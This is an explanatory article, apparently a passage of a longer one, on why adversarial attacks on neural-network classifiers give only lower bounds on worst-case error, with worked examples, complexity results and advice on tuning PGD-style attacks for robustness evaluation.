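# Why adversarial attacks give only lower bounds on a classifier's worst case, and how to read an attack's reported impact

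## What an attack measures and what "worst case" means

An adversarial attack is a search for a small change to a classifier's input or training data that does as much damage as possible. Researchers run attacks to find out how badly a classifier can fail, and they usually report a single figure, such as the share of test images it still classifies correctly under attack. That figure describes the worst change the search found. A worse one may exist, and for a neural network nobody usually knows how much worse. Attacks on inputs have drawn most of the attention, and they show the problem most simply.

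A classifier assigns an input to one of several classes. A digit classifier, for example, uses an image's pixel values to compute a score for each of the ten digits and outputs the digit with the highest score. The margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest score among the other classes, so it is positive when the classifier is right. The loss is a number that rises as the correct class's score falls relative to the others. Training adjusts the classifier's weights to lower the average loss. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the input to raise the loss, as *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks* (Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2018) explains.

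An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered in this way so that the classifier errs. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) after finding that changes too small to notice could make image classifiers fail. Random noise does far less harm. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, adversarial changes of typical size 0.06, on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, reduced a small network's accuracy to 0%. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, but accuracy was still 51%.

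Random testing is therefore a poor way to find rare failures. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a system that fails once in a billion random cases. A million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of hitting a failure, so the system will almost certainly look the same as one that never fails.

The attacker needs a limit on how much the input can change, because otherwise replacing a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog would count as fooling the classifier. This limit is called the perturbation budget, written ε, and it is the largest change allowed under a stated measure. For images, the usual rule is that no pixel value may change by more than ε. Ordinary image files store 256 brightness levels per colour channel, so a budget of 8/255 lets each value change by up to eight levels. Other tasks need different rules.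 Carlini and colleagues point out that for malware, the size of the change may not matter at all, as long as the altered program still does its malicious work.

### The worst case as a maximum

Write x for the input, y for its correct class and δ for a change. The worst-case impact, also called worst-case sensitivity, is the largest loss that any change within the budget can cause:

worst-case impact = max of loss(x + δ, y) over all allowed δ

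An attack returns one change, δ′. The loss on the changed input, loss(x + δ′, y), is the attained impact. The gap is the worst-case impact minus the attained impact.

The gap is never negative, because δ′ is one of the candidates over which the maximum is taken, and its loss cannot exceed that maximum. This holds however the attacker chose δ′, whether the attack is crude or sophisticated. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) therefore treats the result of any attack as a valid lower bound. It calls the gap, averaged over the data, the model's "obscurity" to that attack.

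An attack that finds an allowed change that makes the classifier err has proved that the change does harm, since anyone can run the classifier on the altered input and confirm the error. A failed attack doesn't show whether no damaging change exists or the search missed one. *On the tightness of linear relaxation based robustness certification methods* (Tang, 2022) states that a failed attack on a single input at a given radius does not guarantee that the model is safe for that input at that radius. Carlini and colleagues call robustness a "negative goal" because a defender has to show that no attack works.

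A search can miss many adversarial images, as Uesato and colleagues showed by re-examining a defence that used a neural network to remove suspicious noise from each image before classifying it. The original evaluation built its adversarial images against the undefended classifier and tried them on the defended one. The defended model kept 75% accuracy on ImageNet, a large set of photographs, at a budget of 2/255. Uesato and colleagues then attacked the cleaner and the classifier together with PGD (projected gradient descent), which repeatedly takes a small step to increase the loss and moves back inside the budget if the step leaves it. Accuracy fell to 0%, although this test used the same model and budget and changed only the search.

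A larger test set would not have exposed the problem. In ordinary testing, the average loss on fresh examples is an unbiased estimate of the true average, and more examples make it more precise. The average loss under an attack is biased downwards as an estimate of the average worst-case loss, because the loss the attack finds on each input is at most the worst case for that input. More inputs make this estimate more precise but don't remove the bias.

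### The three numbers that papers report

Papers seldom report the loss itself. They report one of three quantities, and the direction of the inequality depends on which one.

Worst-case error is the share of test inputs on which some allowed change makes the classifier err. It is the worst-case impact averaged over the test set, with a loss of 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Robust accuracy is the remaining share, the inputs that the classifier gets right under every allowed change. Leaving the input alone is an allowed change, so an input that the classifier gets wrong from the start does not count towards robust accuracy, however stable the wrong answer is. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) defines robust accuracy as requiring both that the original answer is right and that no allowed change makes it wrong, and points out that robust accuracy at a budget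 of zero is ordinary accuracy. Minimum distortion is the size of the smallest change that makes the classifier err on a single input. Papers usually give its mean or median over a test set.

An invented test set of ten images shows how an attack gets all three wrong. The size of a change is measured in brightness levels, the budget is 8 levels, and the attacker looks for the smallest damaging change to each image.

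| Image | Smallest damaging change that exists | Smallest one the attack found | Status at budget 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | wrong before any attack |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | attack succeeds |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | attack succeeds |
| 4 | 5 | 6 | attack succeeds |
| 5 | 6 | 11 | vulnerable, attack fails |
| 6 | 7 | 10 | vulnerable, attack fails |
| 7 | 9 | 9 | robust |
| 8 | 12 | 14 | robust |
| 9 | 15 | 15 | robust |
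| 10 | 20 | 26 | robust |

Six images have a damaging change within the budget, and the attack finds four of them. The reported figures come out as follows.

| Quantity | True value | Value from the attack | How to read the attack's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case error | 60% | 40% | at least 40% |
| Robust accuracy | 40% | 60% | at most 60% |
| Mean minimum distortion | 7.9 | 9.7 | at most 9.7 |

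An attack gives a lower bound on worst-case error and upper bounds on robust accuracy and minimum distortion. A weak attack therefore makes errors look rarer, accuracy higher and inputs harder to push into misclassification than they really are.

An attack can also be exact without anyone knowing it. Here it found the true minimum for images 3, 7 and 9, but the attacker sees only the column of sizes found, which doesn't show which of them are true minimums. At a budget of 3, the attack also gives the correct robust accuracy, 70%, although it overestimates the minimum distortion of image 2. That correct figure is no evidence that the attack's figures at other budgets are correct.

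### Below, exactly, or from above

The tutorial chapter *From adversarial examples to training robust models* lists three ways to deal with a maximum that is hard to compute. The first is to search for a large value, as attacks do, which gives a lower bound. The second is to solve the problem exactly with a complete verifier, which, given enough time, returns either a damaging change or a proof that none exists. The third is to solve an easier problem whose answer is certain to be at least as large, which gives an upper bound. A proof of such a bound, called a certificate, guarantees that no change within the budget can do more than a stated amount of damage.

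Suppose that someone runs a certification method on the ten images and it proves images 8, 9 and 10 safe at budget 8. Image 7 is safe too, but only narrowly, and the method is too coarse to prove it. At most seven images can then be vulnerable, and the true error lies between the two bounds:

```
Worst-case error at budget 8

0%                 40%       60%  70%           100%
|-------------------[---------*----]--------------|
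                 attack     true  proof
```

The proof underestimates robust accuracy, whereas the attack overestimates it. The proof guarantees at least 30%, when the true figure is 40%. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) describes the same effect in practice, where a loose verifier fails to certify some inputs that are robust, so the reported figure reflects the quality of both the verifier and the model.

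*Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* (Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) reports such intervals for two small networks on MNIST, where an attack may change each pixel by up to a tenth of its range. PGD with five random restarts (new runs from different starting points) produced 15% error on the first network, and a certificate proved that no attack could produce more than 35%. For the second network, the figures were 22% and 26%. The first network looks more robust if we compare attack results, but less robust if we compare certificates. The second network's interval lies entirely within the first's, so we can't tell from these results which has the lower worst-case error.

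Exact answers remove that ambiguity where computing them is feasible. In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) used formal verification to construct adversarial examples and prove that no smaller change would work. They showed that adversarial retraining, a defence that trains a network on attacked inputs, raised the necessary distortion by a factor of 4.2. An ordinary attack could not have established that factor, because it gives only an upper bound on the necessary distortion before and after the defence, and the ratio of two upper bounds can be larger or smaller than the true ratio. But exact answers are slow to compute. In 2018 Raghunathan and colleagues put the time at up to several hours or more for a single input, even on networks with a few hundred hidden units.

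### Linear classifiers, where the attack is exact

For one family of models the largest damage takes a line of algebra. Consider a classifier with two classes that computes w·x + b, a weighted sum of the input's features plus a constant, and chooses the first class when the result is positive. Suppose the first class is correct, so that the result can serve as the margin. A change δ shifts it by w₁δ₁ + w₂δ₂ + … + wₙδₙ. If each feature may move by at most ε, then feature i can lower the margin by at most ε|wᵢ|, and it does so when it moves by the full ε against the sign of its weight. No feature's contribution depends on any other's, so the attacker can have all of these reductions at once. The margin falls by exactly

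ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

and no allowed change can lower it further.

For example, a linear classifier with weights (2, −1, 0.5, −3) and constant 0.2 is given the input (0.6, 0.4, 0.8, 0.3). The margin is 1.2 − 0.4 + 0.4 − 0.9 + 0.2 = 0.5, so the classifier is right. The absolute weights add up to 6.5, so a budget of 0.1 can lower the margin by up to 0.65. The attacked input is (0.5, 0.5, 0.7, 0.4), and its margin is −0.15, so the classifier is now wrong. The minimum distortion can also be computed exactly. The margin reaches zero at a budget of 0.5/6.5, or about 0.077, and any larger budget is enough to flip the answer.

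In the same example, the common logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−margin)), rises whenever the margin falls, so the best attack on the margin is also the best attack on the loss. The worst-case impact is 0.77, up from 0.47 on the unaltered input. A simpler attack that adds 0.1 to every feature lowers the margin to 0.35 and raises the loss to 0.53. This attained impact leaves a gap of 0.24. The classifier's answer also stays correct under the simpler attack, so anyone who saw only that attack might call the input robust.

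With many features, small changes add up. If a linear model's weights average 0.05 in absolute value, an attack on a 784-pixel image can reduce the margin by 3.9 with the same budget of 0.1 per pixel. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) used this effect to explain why even simple linear models have adversarial examples.

For logistic regression with more than two classes, the exact method is to repeat the two-class calculation for each wrong class, using the difference between its weights and those of the correct class, and to check whether any of the margins can fall below zero. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) describes a one-step attack along the signs of the loss gradient as finding the most damaging change in this case too. That is not true in general, because the gradient combines all the wrong classes, and a change that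 favours one need not favour the others.

The one-step attack comes from Goodfellow and colleagues, who call it the fast gradient sign method. It moves every feature by ε in whichever direction raises the loss at the starting point. On a logistic regression model that told 3s from 7s with 1.6% error, a budget of 0.25 raised the error to 99%. The attack is exact for this model because it is linear, so 99% is its worst-case error on those images at that budget. At the same budget, the method produced 89.4% error on a maxout network, a kind of neural network, trained on all ten digits. In a neural network the gradient can change as the input moves, so the best direction at the start may not be the best one across the whole budget, and 89.4% is only a lower bound on the worst-case error.

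## Why a search cannot show that its result is the largest

Following the gradient finds the worst case of a linear classifier because the best direction is the same everywhere. A single hidden neuron is enough to break this. A neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant and applies an activation function to the result. The most common one is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, so ReLU(z) = max(0, z). Consider a network with one input x and one hidden neuron, whose loss is

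L(x) = x + 10·ReLU(−x − 0.6)

The unaltered input is x = 0 and the budget is 1, so the attacker may choose any x from −1 to 1.

To the right of x = −0.6, the neuron outputs zero and L(x) = x. To the left, the neuron switches on and L(x) = −9x − 6, which climbs steeply as x falls. The graph is a lopsided V with its lowest point at x = −0.6. Its long, gentle arm reaches a loss of 1 at x = 1, and its short, steep arm reaches a loss of 3 at x = −1.

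Suppose the attacker runs PGD from x = 0 with steps of 0.1. The slope there is 1, so the input moves right to 0.1, then 0.2, and reaches 1 after ten steps. The next step would leave the budget, so PGD moves the input back to 1, where it stays. The loss has risen at every step, and no small allowed move from x = 1 raises it further, so this point is a local maximum. The global maximum, the highest point in the whole budget, is at x = −1. The attained impact is 1 and the worst-case impact is 3, a gap of 2.

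The record of the run contains no sign of this. If the network had no hidden neuron and its loss were x, the same run would visit the same inputs and record the same losses and gradients, and 1 would be the right answer. The same problem affects any search that evaluates the loss and its gradient at a limited number of points, because another network could have the same losses and gradients at those points but a higher peak between them. An attacker who has the network's weights could try to calculate the maximum from them instead, but for large networks that can take an enormous amount of computation.

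Restarting the search from other points helps, but it can still miss the global maximum. Every start to the left of −0.6 leads to that maximum, but this region has length 0.4 in an interval of length 2, so it contains only 20% of the possible starting points. Ten random starts all miss it with probability 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%.

### The same function with ten inputs

Suppose the loss is instead the sum of ten copies of L, each with its own input. The slope along each input depends only on that input, so PGD moves each one as before. Each input has a 20% chance of ending at −1, where it contributes 3 to the loss. Otherwise it ends at 1 and contributes 1. If k inputs end at −1, the total loss is 10 + 2k. The global maximum is 30, and a run from a random start reaches 14 on average.

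| Inputs that end at −1 | Loss | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10.7% |
| 1 | 12 | 26.8% |
| 2 | 14 | 30.2% |
| 3 | 16 | 20.1% |
| 4 | 18 | 8.8% |
| 5 | 20 | 2.6% |
| 6 or more | 22 to 30 | 0.6% |

Suppose the classifier errs only when the loss is above 20. One run then succeeds with probability of about 0.6%, and 100 restarts all fail about 53% of the time. In most of those failures, the highest loss found is exactly 20. The loss can reach 30, but a single run has only about a one in ten million chance of finding that value. An attacker could therefore mistake 100 converged runs that all failed to fool the classifier for decent evidence of robustness.

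Damaging changes are common in this example. The box of allowed inputs has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 corners, all of them local maxima, and the loss is above 20 at 386 of them. An attacker who picked a corner at random would succeed 38% of the time. PGD succeeds much less often because the gradient leads away from the high-loss corners from most starting points.

More inputs make restarts less useful. With twenty copies and an error threshold of 40, a single run succeeds about 0.06% of the time, and 100 restarts all fail about 95% of the time. An attacker who knew that the loss was a sum of separate terms could skip the restarts and check both ends of each interval, which takes 20 evaluations of L in the ten-input case. An image classifier's loss doesn't split up this way, because the effect of changing one pixel depends on the others.

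### What makes ascent safe

Papers often explain the problem by calling the attacker's task "nonconvex", which can be confusing here because L is convex. A function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph, and concave if the line never passes above it. L(x) is the larger of x and −9x − 6, and the maximum of two straight lines is always convex.

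Bai, Gautam and colleagues (2021) point out in *Practical Convex Formulation of Robust One-hidden-layer Neural Network Training* that every local minimum of a convex program is also a global one. Walking downhill on the V therefore leads to its lowest point from any start. An attacker instead maximises the loss L, and a local maximum is guaranteed to be global when L is concave and the search is over a convex set, meaning a set that contains the whole segment between any two of its points. Optimisation problems are usually written as minimisations, so the attacker's problem becomes minimising −L. It is called "nonconvex" because −L is not convex.

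Suppose x is a local maximum of a concave function, but the function is higher at another allowed point z. The allowed set is convex, so it contains the whole segment from x to z. Because the function is concave, its values along that segment lie on or above the straight line from its value at x to its higher value at z. The function therefore exceeds its value at x at points as close to x as we like, which contradicts the assumption that x is a local maximum.

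The usual budget of at most ε per pixel is a convex set, so any local maxima that fall short of the true maximum come from the shape of the loss. If we change the weight of 10 in the one-input network to −10, the loss becomes x − 10·ReLU(−x − 0.6), which is concave, and ascent from every starting point ends at the true maximum, x = 1. A linear function is also concave, which is why the attacks on linear classifiers were guaranteed to find the true maximum. Trained networks mix positive and negative weights over many layers, and their loss is usually neither convex nor concave. Bai and colleagues conclude that PGD is not guaranteed to find the true worst case.

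A convex loss over a box has a maximum at one of the corners. If all inputs but one stay fixed, moving that one to one end of its range or the other won't lower the loss, and we can repeat this for each input in turn. But the box for a 784-pixel image has 2⁷⁸⁴ corners, a number with 237 digits, and finding the one with the highest loss can be very hard when the inputs interact.

*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) describes a convex network of this kind. It has one input between 0 and 1 for each point of a graph, and it adds up |xᵢ − xⱼ| over all linked pairs, using two ReLUs per link. Its maximum is the largest number of links that can run between groups when we divide the points into two groups. Finding that number is the MAX-CUT problem, for which no fast exact method is known.

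Gradient ascent can stop below the maximum even with only four points linked in a ring. From (0.9, 0.8, 0.2, 0.1), the gradient pushes the first input up to 1 and the last down to 0. The two middle inputs don't move, because any small change widens one difference and narrows another by the same amount. The search stops at a value of 2, but the maximum is 4, at (1, 0, 1, 0).

### Linear pieces and converged runs

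A ReLU is either active, passing its input through unchanged, or inactive, outputting zero. Once we fix which neurons are active, only sums and multiplications by constants remain, so the network's scores are linear functions of the input. The network is therefore made up of linear pieces, each with a different pattern of active neurons. L has one neuron and two pieces, and the sum of ten copies has ten neurons and 1,024 pieces.

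In a network with one hidden layer, each neuron divides the input space with a flat boundary, and the pieces are the regions between these boundaries. A hundred neurons can cut a space of five inputs into about 79 million pieces, and a space of ten inputs into about 19 trillion. Neurons in later layers can cut each of these pieces again. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) gives an upper bound on the number of pieces for deeper networks. This bound grows as the number of neurons per layer raised to a power equal to the number of hidden layers times the number of inputs.

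The gradient describes only the piece that contains the current input, not where the next boundary lies or how the slope changes beyond it. PGD adjusts its direction as it crosses boundaries, but it computes gradients only in the pieces it visits.

A gradient of zero is also weak evidence that a search has found the largest loss. If we drop the first term of L, the loss becomes 10·ReLU(−x − 0.6), which is zero for every x above −0.6. The gradient there is also zero, so PGD stays where it starts for 80% of starting points. Zero is the smallest value this loss can take, and the largest is 4, at x = −1.

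A converged run can establish at most that its endpoint is a local maximum. When PGD stopped at x = 1 on the original L, the slope was still 1, and only the budget kept x from increasing further. In the ring example, the search stopped where some slopes were zero and the others pointed out of the box. Both endpoints were local maxima. To show that a local maximum is global, the attacker needs information about the rest of the budget.

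### How hard the exact problem is

An attacker with the weights could in principle examine every linear piece. Complexity theorists study whether a much quicker method exists that works for every network. A method counts as quick if it runs in polynomial time, meaning its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.

A yes-or-no problem is in the class NP if every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. An NP-complete problem is in NP and is at least as hard as every other problem in NP, so a polynomial-time method for one NP-complete problem would let us solve every NP problem in polynomial time. The standard assumption, written P ≠ NP, is that no such method exists.

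Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, asked whether some input within given linear limits makes a ReLU network produce an output within given linear limits, and showed that the problem is NP-complete. Their proof turns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and the question is whether some choice of true and false satisfies every clause. With 1 for true and 0 for false, a ReLU can compute this clause as

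1 − ReLU(1 − (a + b + (1 − c)))

The result is 0 when a and b are false and c is true, and 1 otherwise. Adding the results for all the clauses gives the number of clauses that are true, so finding an input with the highest possible output would solve the puzzle.

But a network also accepts inputs between 0 and 1. If a, b and c are all one half, the sum inside the brackets is 1.5 and the clause counts as satisfied. Setting every input to one half would make every clause count as satisfied, even in a contradictory formula. Katz and colleagues added a component meant to force each input close to 0 or 1. Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, showed that this component let intermediate values through, and replaced it with one that works. They also repaired the proof that the problem belongs to NP. The original proof used the input itself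 as the short proof of a "yes", but didn't show that the input can be written in a reasonable number of digits. Sälzer and Lange used the list of active neurons instead, which leaves a linear program that a computer can solve quickly.

*Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) builds a ReLU network from a 3-SAT formula. Rounding each of the network's inputs to 0 or 1 never lowers its output, so the largest output over all inputs is the largest number of clauses that any true-or-false assignment satisfies. For a formula with m clauses, this maximum is m if the formula has a solution and at most m − 1 if it doesn't. A search that always found the maximum of a ReLU network in polynomial time would therefore also solve 3-SAT in polynomial time.

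These results concern general questions about a network's outputs. *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (Marro and Lombardi, 2023) proves the version that matters most to an attacker. It is NP-complete to decide whether any change to a given input, within a given budget, alters a ReLU classifier's answer. The proof assumes that each input has a fixed number of bits, as ordinary image files do. The result holds when the budget limits the largest change to any feature, and also for several other measures of the change's size.

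Sälzer and Lange showed that the general problem remains NP-hard (at least as hard as every problem in NP) even for networks with one hidden layer and a single output. They also found that it can be solved in polynomial time if the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed limit, because this also limits the number of activation patterns.

Froese and colleagues showed that, for ReLU networks in general, even approximating the maximum output within any fixed factor is NP-hard. This is because it is already hard to decide whether the output can ever be positive. A method guaranteed to reach a thousandth of the maximum would decide this, since a thousandth of a positive number is still positive. Some other hard problems are easier to approximate. For MAX-CUT, a simple polynomial-time method always achieves at least half of the maximum.

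Minimum distortion is also hard to approximate. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) showed in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can always estimate the minimum distortion to within a factor of about ln n, where n is the number of neurons. The theorem describes how the problem scales, so it can't be used to predict how far off an estimate will be on a particular network. It applies when the size of a change is measured by adding up the absolute changes to all features, and doesn't cover the per-pixel budget that most image papers use.

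### One example against every possible change

One altered image that fools a classifier proves it is vulnerable, but proving robustness requires ruling out every allowed change. Marro and Lombardi point out that deciding whether an input has no adversarial example is coNP-complete. The class coNP contains the problems whose "no" answers have short proofs. If every robust input had a short proof of its robustness, NP and coNP would be the same class, and most complexity theorists think they are different.

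The direct way to prove that a result is the largest is to solve a linear program for every pattern of active neurons. In the worst case, as Katz and colleagues note, a network with n ReLUs has 2ⁿ patterns, which is about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 ReLUs. Many patterns never occur, and an algorithm can skip them by listing only the network's linear pieces. But Froese and colleagues showed that listing the pieces is in general close to the best possible method, assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis. This assumption, which is stronger than P ≠ NP, is that no method can solve 3-SAT substantially faster than exponential time.

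Some robust inputs have short proofs of robustness, and certification methods find many of these proofs. But if P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time method can certify every robust input without also certifying some that are not robust.

Marro and Lombardi also compared attacking a network with training one to be robust. An attacker looks for one change to the input that alters the answer, whereas a defender looks for weights that keep the answer the same under every change. The added "for every" condition puts the training problem in a class called Σ₂ᵖ, which contains the problems that would be in NP if a computer could solve any NP problem in one step. They proved that finding robust weights is complete for this class, even for a single input. Under a standard conjecture that generalises P ≠ NP, robust training is therefore strictly harder than attacking in the worst case. They suggest this is one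 reason attackers keep breaking new defences.

I would not lean on that explanation too heavily.

In the theorem, the architecture and the set of permitted weights are part of the problem, and the proof chooses them to encode a logic puzzle. A real defender can pick an architecture that is easier to make robust. The comparison also depends on when the defence acts. Marro and Lombardi describe a defence that runs an exact attack on each incoming input and flags the input if the attack succeeds. Here the attacker has the harder problem, because running the defence is NP-hard, while fooling it with a change larger than its intended budget is Σ₂ᵖ-hard.

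### Worst networks and typical ones

These theorems concern the hardest networks of a given kind. The networks in the proofs are built to encode logic puzzles rather than trained, so an attacker could reasonably object that the networks people use may be much easier.

Katz and colleagues verified properties of 45 networks for an aircraft collision-avoidance system. Each network had 300 ReLUs, so checking all 2³⁰⁰ patterns of active and inactive ReLUs would have been infeasible. Their program could ignore many of the ReLUs, which shrank the search by a factor of ten or more. On small image networks, Marro and Lombardi found that a pool of seven attacks overestimated the minimum distortion, the smallest input change that causes a misclassification, by only about 2% to 5% on average.

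Theorems about random networks support the same conclusion. *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) proves that, in most random ReLU networks whose layers get narrower, following the gradient over a short distance flips the output. *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, 2021) shows that one step is enough in networks with two layers. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) extends this to random convolutional networks, a type common in image recognition, with a success probability of at least 95%. This last result requires a fixed number of layers and a smooth activation function, which excludes ReLU.

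The change needed in these theorems is roughly the length of the input vector divided by the square root of the number of features. For a small colour image with 3,072 values, that is about 2% of the image's length, up to a constant factor. Daniely and Mehalel describe this distance as essentially the smallest possible. Because of the constant factor, an attack could find a change twice as large as the minimum and still satisfy the theorem. The theorems also assume random weights, which describe a network before training. Robustness claims usually concern networks trained to resist attacks, where a search is most likely to fail.

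Soltanalian addressed a different version of the objection, that hard networks might depend on exact weights and a little noise would remove the hardness. The proof adds random noise with a standard deviation of about 0.0005 to every weight and bias of a network with one hidden layer. Even with this noise, no exact verifier can have a polynomial expected running time on every such network unless randomised programs can solve all NP problems quickly. But the proof still starts from a network chosen to be difficult, and Soltanalian does not claim that typical trained networks are hard.

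The theorems mean that no one can justify an attack's result by saying that the method always finds the maximum quickly. The justification has to come from the network in question. The theorems don't show that a particular attack has missed the maximum. Marro and Lombardi note that results about average difficulty would need assumptions about the training data and are very hard to prove outside special cases.

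### When the gradient does give the exact answer

In some special cases a proof is available. In *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023) proved that when a flat boundary separates two classes of data, the gradient of any loss that increases with the classifier's error points along the shortest route to the boundary. Random changes almost never cross the boundary when there are many features. For 3,072 features, their bound on the chance is about one in ten million, even if the random changes can be up to ten times as large as the smallest damaging one.

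The same guarantee holds for a ReLU network if no neuron switches on or off anywhere within the budget. The attacker then stays on one linear piece of the network, so the one-step attack gives the exact worst case for the margin between two classes. Bai and colleagues train networks with one hidden layer under constraints that keep the same neurons active for each training input under every allowed change. With the hinge loss, which is zero for a large enough margin and rises linearly below that, the worst change then moves every feature by the full ε, and a formula gives the direction.

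For the function L around x = 0, the neuron stays inactive for any budget up to 0.6, so the gradient attack is provably exact. Between 0.6 and 0.75, the attack still gives the right answer because the steep arm hasn't yet risen above the gentle one, but the argument from a fixed activation pattern no longer proves it. Above 0.75, the answer is wrong, although the run from 0 looks the same as before.

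## Running the search so that the bound is tight

No search can prove that it has found the worst case, but some searches come much closer to it than others on the same network. Much of the difference comes from settings the attacker chooses before the run. PGD is a good example for explaining these settings because it needs little compute and many stronger attacks are variations on it.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write one step of PGD as

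xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇loss(xₜ, y)))

Here xₜ is the input after t steps, α is the step size and ∇loss is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. The sign function keeps only the sign of each feature's gradient, so every feature with a nonzero gradient moves by α. Π then moves the result back to the nearest allowed input. Suppose a pixel starts at brightness 100, the budget is 8 levels, α is 2 and the gradient stays positive. The pixel goes to 102, 104, 106 and 108. The next step takes it to 110, and Π returns it to 108. A pixel that started at 250 would stop at 255, the maximum brightness.

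A full attack repeats this step a set number of times from a random allowed starting point, then starts again from another. It should keep the best input found at any step. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) note in *AttackBench* that many implementations instead return the last input of the run, which may be worse than an earlier one.

### The loss function

Many attackers use cross-entropy, the usual training loss. It is the negative logarithm of the probability p that the network assigns to the correct class. Its gradient weights the correct class's score by 1 − p and each wrong class's score by that class's probability. All these weights approach zero as p approaches 1, so when the network is very confident in the correct class, the gradient gives the attacker almost no guidance.

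If a two-class classifier gives the correct class a score of 5 and the wrong class a score of 3, the wrong class has a probability of about 12%. Multiplying every score by 100 doesn't change the classifier's answer on any input, but it reduces the wrong class's probability here to about 10⁻⁸⁷. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds that to zero, so the gradient is also zero and PGD doesn't change the input.

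*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) reports this problem in a published defence for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The model classified 81% of unaltered images correctly. A strong version of PGD with cross-entropy lowered accuracy only to 80%, while the same method with a different loss lowered it to 41%. Dividing the scores by a constant alone made ordinary PGD much more effective.

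One alternative is the margin loss, which is the margin with its sign reversed. It still depends on the scale of the scores. Croce and Hein removed that dependence with the difference of logits ratio, or DLR ("logits" is another word for scores):

DLR = −(correct score − highest wrong score) / (highest score − third-highest score)

For scores of 5, 3 and 1, with the first class correct, the DLR loss is −0.5, and it stays the same if we multiply all three scores by 100. Averaged over 43 models, the attack left 54.0% accuracy with cross-entropy, 49.5% with the margin loss and 48.5% with DLR. On individual models, the margin loss left accuracy up to 21 points higher than DLR did, and never more than 5 points lower. *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) found no single loss that was reliable on every model, but combining cross-entropy with a margin-type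 loss in one run always beat using either alone.

A badly chosen loss often produces gradient entries that are exactly zero. Another sign of a bad loss is that accuracy under attack changes when the attacker divides all scores by a positive constant. The division leaves every answer the same, so the true robust accuracy is unchanged and the difference must come from the search.

### Step size and number of steps

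A run of K steps of size α can move each feature by at most Kα, and crossing the whole budget from one side to the other takes 2ε. With a budget of 8 levels and steps of 0.1 levels, 100 steps cover at most 10 of the 16 levels needed. If α is too large, the input jumps back and forth without settling on a peak. A plot of the loss against the number of steps shows both mistakes. If the steps are too small, the loss is still climbing at the end, and if they are too large, it keeps rising and falling.

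A fixed step of about ε/10 is popular. In *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019) report that this setting, combined with cross-entropy loss, was suboptimal on every dataset and model they had tested over the previous year. They usually start with larger steps, then cut the step size tenfold halfway through the run and tenfold again three quarters of the way through.

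Croce and Hein's version, Auto-PGD, adjusts the step size automatically. It starts with a step size of α = 2ε, large enough to cross the allowed range in one step. In a run of 100 steps, it checks progress at steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if neither the step size nor the best loss has changed since then. After halving, it returns to the best input found so far. With cross-entropy, Auto-PGD beat the best of six fixed-step versions of PGD on 32 of 43 models. Most of the exceptions were models with gradient masking, where a fixed step of 2ε worked best.

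A better step-size schedule doesn't help a search that starts on the wrong slope. On the V-shaped loss L(x) = x + 10·ReLU(−x − 0.6), with a start at 0 and a budget of 1, Auto-PGD goes to the lower peak at x = 1 and stays there, as ordinary PGD does.

Carlini and colleagues recommend choosing the number of steps by doubling it and checking whether the attack succeeds more often. At a budget of 8/255, they expect gradient attacks on ordinary image sets to converge within 100 or 1,000 steps, but they mention cases where a million steps were needed. In *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness*, Liang, Liang and colleagues (2023) ran two common attacks for up to 500 steps on 88 CIFAR-10 images and up to 1,000 steps on 85 ImageNet images. The best result often came after the default stopping point, and the number of steps needed varied from image to image. This matters less for robust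 accuracy, because further steps make no difference once an image has fooled the classifier.

Liang and colleagues prefer to stop a run when a test shows that small moves no longer improve the result. The test detects runs that need more steps, but a run that passes can still have ended at a local maximum that is lower than the global one.

### Restarts and target classes

Restarts address the problem of a search starting at a point that leads to a poor local optimum. Gowal and colleagues suggest tuning the other settings with a single start, then using the remaining computing time for restarts. If the attack's success rate keeps rising as restarts are added, the search has not yet found all the adversarial examples it can.

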